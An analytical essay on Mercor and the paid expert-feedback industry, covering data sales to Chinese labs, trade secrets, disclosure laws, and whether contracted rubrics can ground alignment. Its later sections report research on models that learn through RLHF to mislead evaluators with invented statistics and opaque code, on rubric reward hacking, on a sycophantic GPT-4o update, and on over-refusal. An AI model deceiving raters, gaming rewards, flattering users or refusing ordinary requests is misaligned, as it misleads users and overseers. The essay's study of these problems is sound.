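Both critics' companies compete with Mercor and would gain if American labs stopped using it, so their claims need checking, but Foody has conceded the basic fact. The remaining dispute is about what Mercor sells. If it hires engineers to write new tasks for a Chinese lab, it passes on general skill, perhaps including habits those engineers learned on American projects. Reselling tasks that an American lab had ordered would be much more serious. EconoTimes reports that ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold Alibaba reinforcement-learning environments for software engineering. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee had made purchases, without identifying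 the product. Neither finding shows that the material came from an American lab's order. Forbes also describes standardized datasets that suppliers can offer to several buyers, which would not reveal any single lab's plans.

In August Forbes had put the Chinese share of Mercor's revenue at about 2% for the second quarter of 2026. This need not contradict Foody, because sales to China could have held steady or risen slightly while their share fell by half. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, most of it in the second quarter because revenue was rising, so 2% of that quarter's revenue would be a little over $6 million. By autumn its annualized revenue was an estimated $3 billion, or $750 million a quarter, and 1% of that is $7.5 million.

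They are also small compared with what Chinese labs reportedly spend. Forbes estimates that the six largest buy about $500 million of data services a year from American companies, though the figure comes from two entrepreneurs who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. At $6 million a quarter, Mercor would supply about 5% of that amount. ChinaTalk named eight other companies in connection with Chinese labs, so Mercor's withdrawal alone would probably make little difference to the labs.

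The newsletter Roko's Basilisk points out that American export controls cover computing power but not expert judgment. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, told King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, that companies that want federal contracts should not help firms the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. Such a restriction could affect Mercor directly, because it reportedly won a US government contract in July (观察者网, *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下*, 2026).

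Keeping clients secret also takes a choice away from contractors. An American engineer may be happy to work for Alibaba or may object strongly, but can't decide whether to do so if they know the buyer only as "the client". Someone who objects to military work likewise can't choose to avoid it.

### Secrets from competitors and former employers

Suppliers guard their customer relationships as closely as their data. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave Scale AI after Meta invested in it, because rival labs feared that their plans would leak. In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee whom Mercor had hired. Scale alleged that the employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents about its customer strategies and had tried to win one of its largest customers for Mercor. Midha, one of Mercor's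 founders, replied that the employee had kept old documents in a personal online folder, that Mercor had never opened them, and that it had offered to have them destroyed. The complaint was about sales strategy, so it reveals little about how either company produces its data.

Former employers of Mercor's experts have a similar worry. Banks and law firms are reluctant to give AI labs their internal data, since a model trained on it might automate their business. Mercor can instead hire people who used to work there. At TechCrunch Disrupt in October 2025, Foody argued that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee. Foody said Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from former workplaces, but conceded that some might, with so much activity on the platform.

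Foody's argument is sound for general skill. A banker who leaves a firm can still value companies and teach a model to do it. But trade-secret law can protect a firm's particular methods, even if the person who reveals them works from memory. Rubrics make it harder to separate general skill from those methods, because they require an expert to spell out what distinguishes excellent work from adequate work. If a lawyer's old firm had an internal checklist for reviewing supply contracts, the easiest way to write a good rubric might be to reproduce it. A ban on uploading files wouldn't prevent this, and the firm would probably never find out, because the lab keeps the rubric secret.

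Consent is clearer when Mercor goes to the owner of the material. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that Mercor has looked for startup founders and chief technology officers who "can authorize access to a substantial, production codebase" for evaluating and possibly training models. Mercor said a few had accepted, but it would not disclose the terms.

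### What the law makes labs disclose

Two laws that require developers to describe their training data leave most of this private. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data used to train them. The European Commission's template for that summary, issued in July 2025, covers post-training as well as earlier stages, so it includes paid feedback. It has a heading for private datasets obtained from third parties, but a general description is enough for any dataset that isn't already publicly known. The template includes a question about which commercially available models generated synthetic data for a company, but none about which companies supplied human judgment.

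California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and what types of labels it has. The law counts fine-tuning and testing as training, so it probably applies to commissioned rubrics and ratings too. But it does not specify how precisely developers must describe a source, so a developer might try to comply with a phrase such as "paid contractors".

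Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety document published in May 2025, had already used similar wording, listing data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the model's training sources without naming a supplier. Neither law would require Anthropic to add the contractors' qualifications, the guidelines they followed or how it resolved their disagreements.

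## Can contracted feedback serve as a basis for alignment?

Paid feedback can make a model much better at legal memos without making it trustworthy. It can serve as a basis for alignment only if the feedback reflects the right aims, raters can recognize good behavior, and the model learns those aims rather than how to get a high score. A model that has perfectly learned a bad instruction is misaligned, and so is one that has learned to impress raters who have good values but too little time to judge its work properly.

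### The safety work Mercor sells

Some of Mercor's work concerns safety directly. Its job listing *AI Safety Red Teamer* offers $70 to $84 an hour to people with at least five years' experience in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity or investigative journalism. Red teamers write prompts meant to make frontier models misbehave on subjects including fraud, biosecurity and political content, then record the failures and contribute to safety benchmarks. Another listing, *AI Safety Experts*, was for similar testing in English and Odia, an Indian language, using set taxonomies and playbooks. It offered $20 to $22 an hour, about what Musen contractors first earned for tagging Instagram videos.

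Mercor has closed a version of that listing for Thai speakers, along with one for an *LLM Red Team Specialist*. It now directs applicants to its general pools for data analysts and machine-learning practitioners, which it says cover the same expertise.

The benchmarks on Mercor's research page all measure professional or software work. Safety appears there only as "safe behavior under uncertainty", in a list of things that good data can improve. The top score on APEX-Agents has risen from 24.0% at launch to 84.2%, but the test doesn't measure whether a model would mislead a client. Labs may order safety work that Mercor never advertises. The safety work it does advertise is mostly a search for failures. A red-teamer can find that a model gives useful advice on committing fraud, or that it refuses to discuss an election, but someone still has to decide what the model should do instead.

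### Whose aims the feedback expresses

Mercor tells applicants to those general pools, "Your standards and expertise become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against." That is a reasonable description for much professional work. A lawyer knows which limitation period applies to the faulty machinery, and the lab probably doesn't. But while a doctor can say how likely a treatment is to help a dying patient, the doctor has no special authority on how hard a model should press the patient to continue it. On questions like that, contractors apply the client's guidelines, regardless of their own views.

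In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF handles such questions badly. They cite an influential 2022 paper in which crowdworkers could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The two goals can conflict, and a model that puts too much weight on harmlessness may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Raters also have an incentive to give the answers they expect their mostly Western employers to want. Even those who answer sincerely are unlikely to represent everyone who will use the model, and their values may change after training.

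Detailed rubrics avoid much of the vagueness that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues describe. But they do so by moving the choice of values back to the lab. If the guidelines are loose, whoever happened to take the job decides what counts as harmful. If they are strict, the lab decides and the contractor carries out the decision. Hiring from more countries would help a lab notice problems it had overlooked, but it wouldn't tell the lab what to do when its contractors disagreed. (The paper also asserts that language models can't reason. That claim has aged badly, but the argument about values doesn't depend on it.)

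A lab could ask the public instead. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each by personal preference. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, deferred others, and rejected some on principle or because they were not feasible.

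Participants in this survey gave their own views, which makes it a better guide to public values than any number of contractors following instructions. But OpenAI chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and didn't ask them afterward whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledges that such a heavily automated process may not be legitimate enough. Part of the 80% agreement may also come from earlier raters rather than the text of the Spec, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences.

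Anthropic writes its principles in-house. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), written with contributions from several Claude models and feedback from outside reviewers, describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses it for AI feedback in training, where it helps to produce synthetic data and rank responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" and aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it, presumably including any instructions to contractors.

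Both companies publish their principles so that people can dispute them, but neither gives the public a vote. Contractors can help apply such principles, but their work can't show that the principles are right.

### Whether raters can recognize good behavior

Even a rater with the right aims can mistake a convincing answer for a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this mistake more likely, using two tasks for which they already had the right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a hard puzzle.

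The researchers trained small models with RLHF, then paid 35 freelancers and 10 students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
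|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Preferences of the public on Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading | Judgments by people with no time limit | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at either task. Approval rose because evaluators accepted more of the wrong outputs, although they spent at least as long on them as before. On the reading task, the trained model invented statistics that sounded authoritative, and it defended wrong answers more consistently. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to follow, so they relied on a few tests they wrote themselves, which the faulty programs passed.

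The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to today's systems. The programming experiment also used a substitute for human feedback. The researchers had noticed that their evaluators checked code with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing two such tests.

More time would probably help, but the reward model in the second row of the table was trained on judgments made without a deadline, and approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. However, the people who evaluated the results had only three minutes, so the experiment doesn't show what careful evaluators would have caught with much more time.

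Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and these models got better at the tasks and misled people far less. A lab can do the same wherever it has a reliable check. Where the check covers only part of the work, the lab can combine it with a rubric. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes research in which such a combination did better than either signal alone. But labs go to Mercor largely for work that no program can check.

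AI assistants could help by criticizing an answer, writing tests for it or arguing the other side, but Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had rarely tried such methods on subtle errors that mislead people. When they tried a detection tool that reads a model's internal activity, it did little better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF. A similar tool had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to produce it.

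Rubrics avoid part of the problem. A lawyer who writes the criteria in advance never sees the model's answer, so its confident tone can't sway them. But the grader that applies the criteria is itself a model that does see the answer, and the model being graded can learn in training to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

### Learning the aim or the score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that rubrics can work well as a training signal. The researchers, at Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, the model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one whose grader had rated each answer from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. The smaller gain is in some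 ways more reassuring, because a model can't raise its score on a multiple-choice test by pleasing a grader.

AI models wrote most of the rubrics. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, physicians' rubrics produced a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics a model wrote using a reference answer and 32.0% for those it wrote without one. The first two scores are too close to rank, but they suggest that experts may contribute more by supplying a good answer than by turning it into a checklist.

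Less than a year later, three of the same researchers helped to show how this kind of training goes wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak grader, again GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then rechecked the grades. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training grader were rejected by all three models. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

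In about a third of the grading errors, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. One criterion for the machinery memo, for example, is that it tell the client what to do next and by when. A lenient grader might give full marks to a memo that gives no deadline, and training would then make such memos more common.

A better grader fixes that kind of mistake but can't make up for a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three judges compare a model's medical answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

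The weighting of the criteria may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the total weight, and criteria about accuracy or things to avoid carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose by 14.9 points, while the share of accuracy and avoidance criteria they met fell by 2.0 points. After weighting, the first change adds about 13 points to the overall score and the second subtracts less than 0.2. A model trained on that score can therefore gain by adding many false or irrelevant sentences if they help it cover one more item.

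This result is limited because AI models, not doctors, judged overall quality, and the researchers ran each training setup only once. Their rubrics also came from an automated collection. HealthBench's physicians wrote more balanced ones, but even these put only 22.5% of the weight on accuracy and things to avoid. Expert contractors may be most useful for writing such criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written warnings about likely mistakes from their rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the warnings were too generic to help, because foreseeing how a model will go wrong often takes human intuition and expertise.

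Developers are working on defenses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. This makes a fixed checklist harder to exploit but can't add criteria that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. Graders also have weaknesses that are hard to write rules against. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length among the things that models learn to exploit.

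In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use, noticeably more sycophantic. It praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

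Those ratings came from ordinary users, not paid experts, so the episode isn't evidence against careful contracted feedback and may even be evidence for it. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no measurement that reflected the problem. The evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let such qualitative concerns block a release even when the metrics look good.

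### Correcting the standard

AI feedback still needs people to write the principles and check that the model applies them as intended. Expert rubrics also have an advantage over reward models, because people can read them. Mahmoud and colleagues found the imbalance in their rubrics by sorting 12,956 criteria into types. A lab that saw the same pattern could ask its experts for more criteria on false or irrelevant claims.

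The labs defend their published principles in a similar way. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that the spec gives people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, told Lawfare that without a published standard, people can't always tell whether a developer intended a model's bad behavior or made a mistake in training.

On this view, the first version of a rubric doesn't have to be right, as long as people find its faults and fix them. That is a good argument for work where the faults eventually show. If the machinery rubric leaves out the notice clause and a client loses a claim as a result, a lawyer can trace the error and add the missing criterion.

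This argument is weaker when faults are hard to see. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company launched the sycophantic model, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI recognized the problem within days, partly because excessive praise is easy to see. An error deep in a long program, or in a scientific argument that its reviewers only half understand, could go unnoticed for years. A rubric for such work can list only what the experts know how to check. If training improves the work on those points but worsens it on others, revising the rubric won't help until someone discovers what it left out.

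The puzzles in the programming experiment came with an average of 34 tests each, written by people with no time limit, so Wen and colleagues could see that evaluators were approving bad code. Without those tests, they would have seen only that approval had risen by 14 points.
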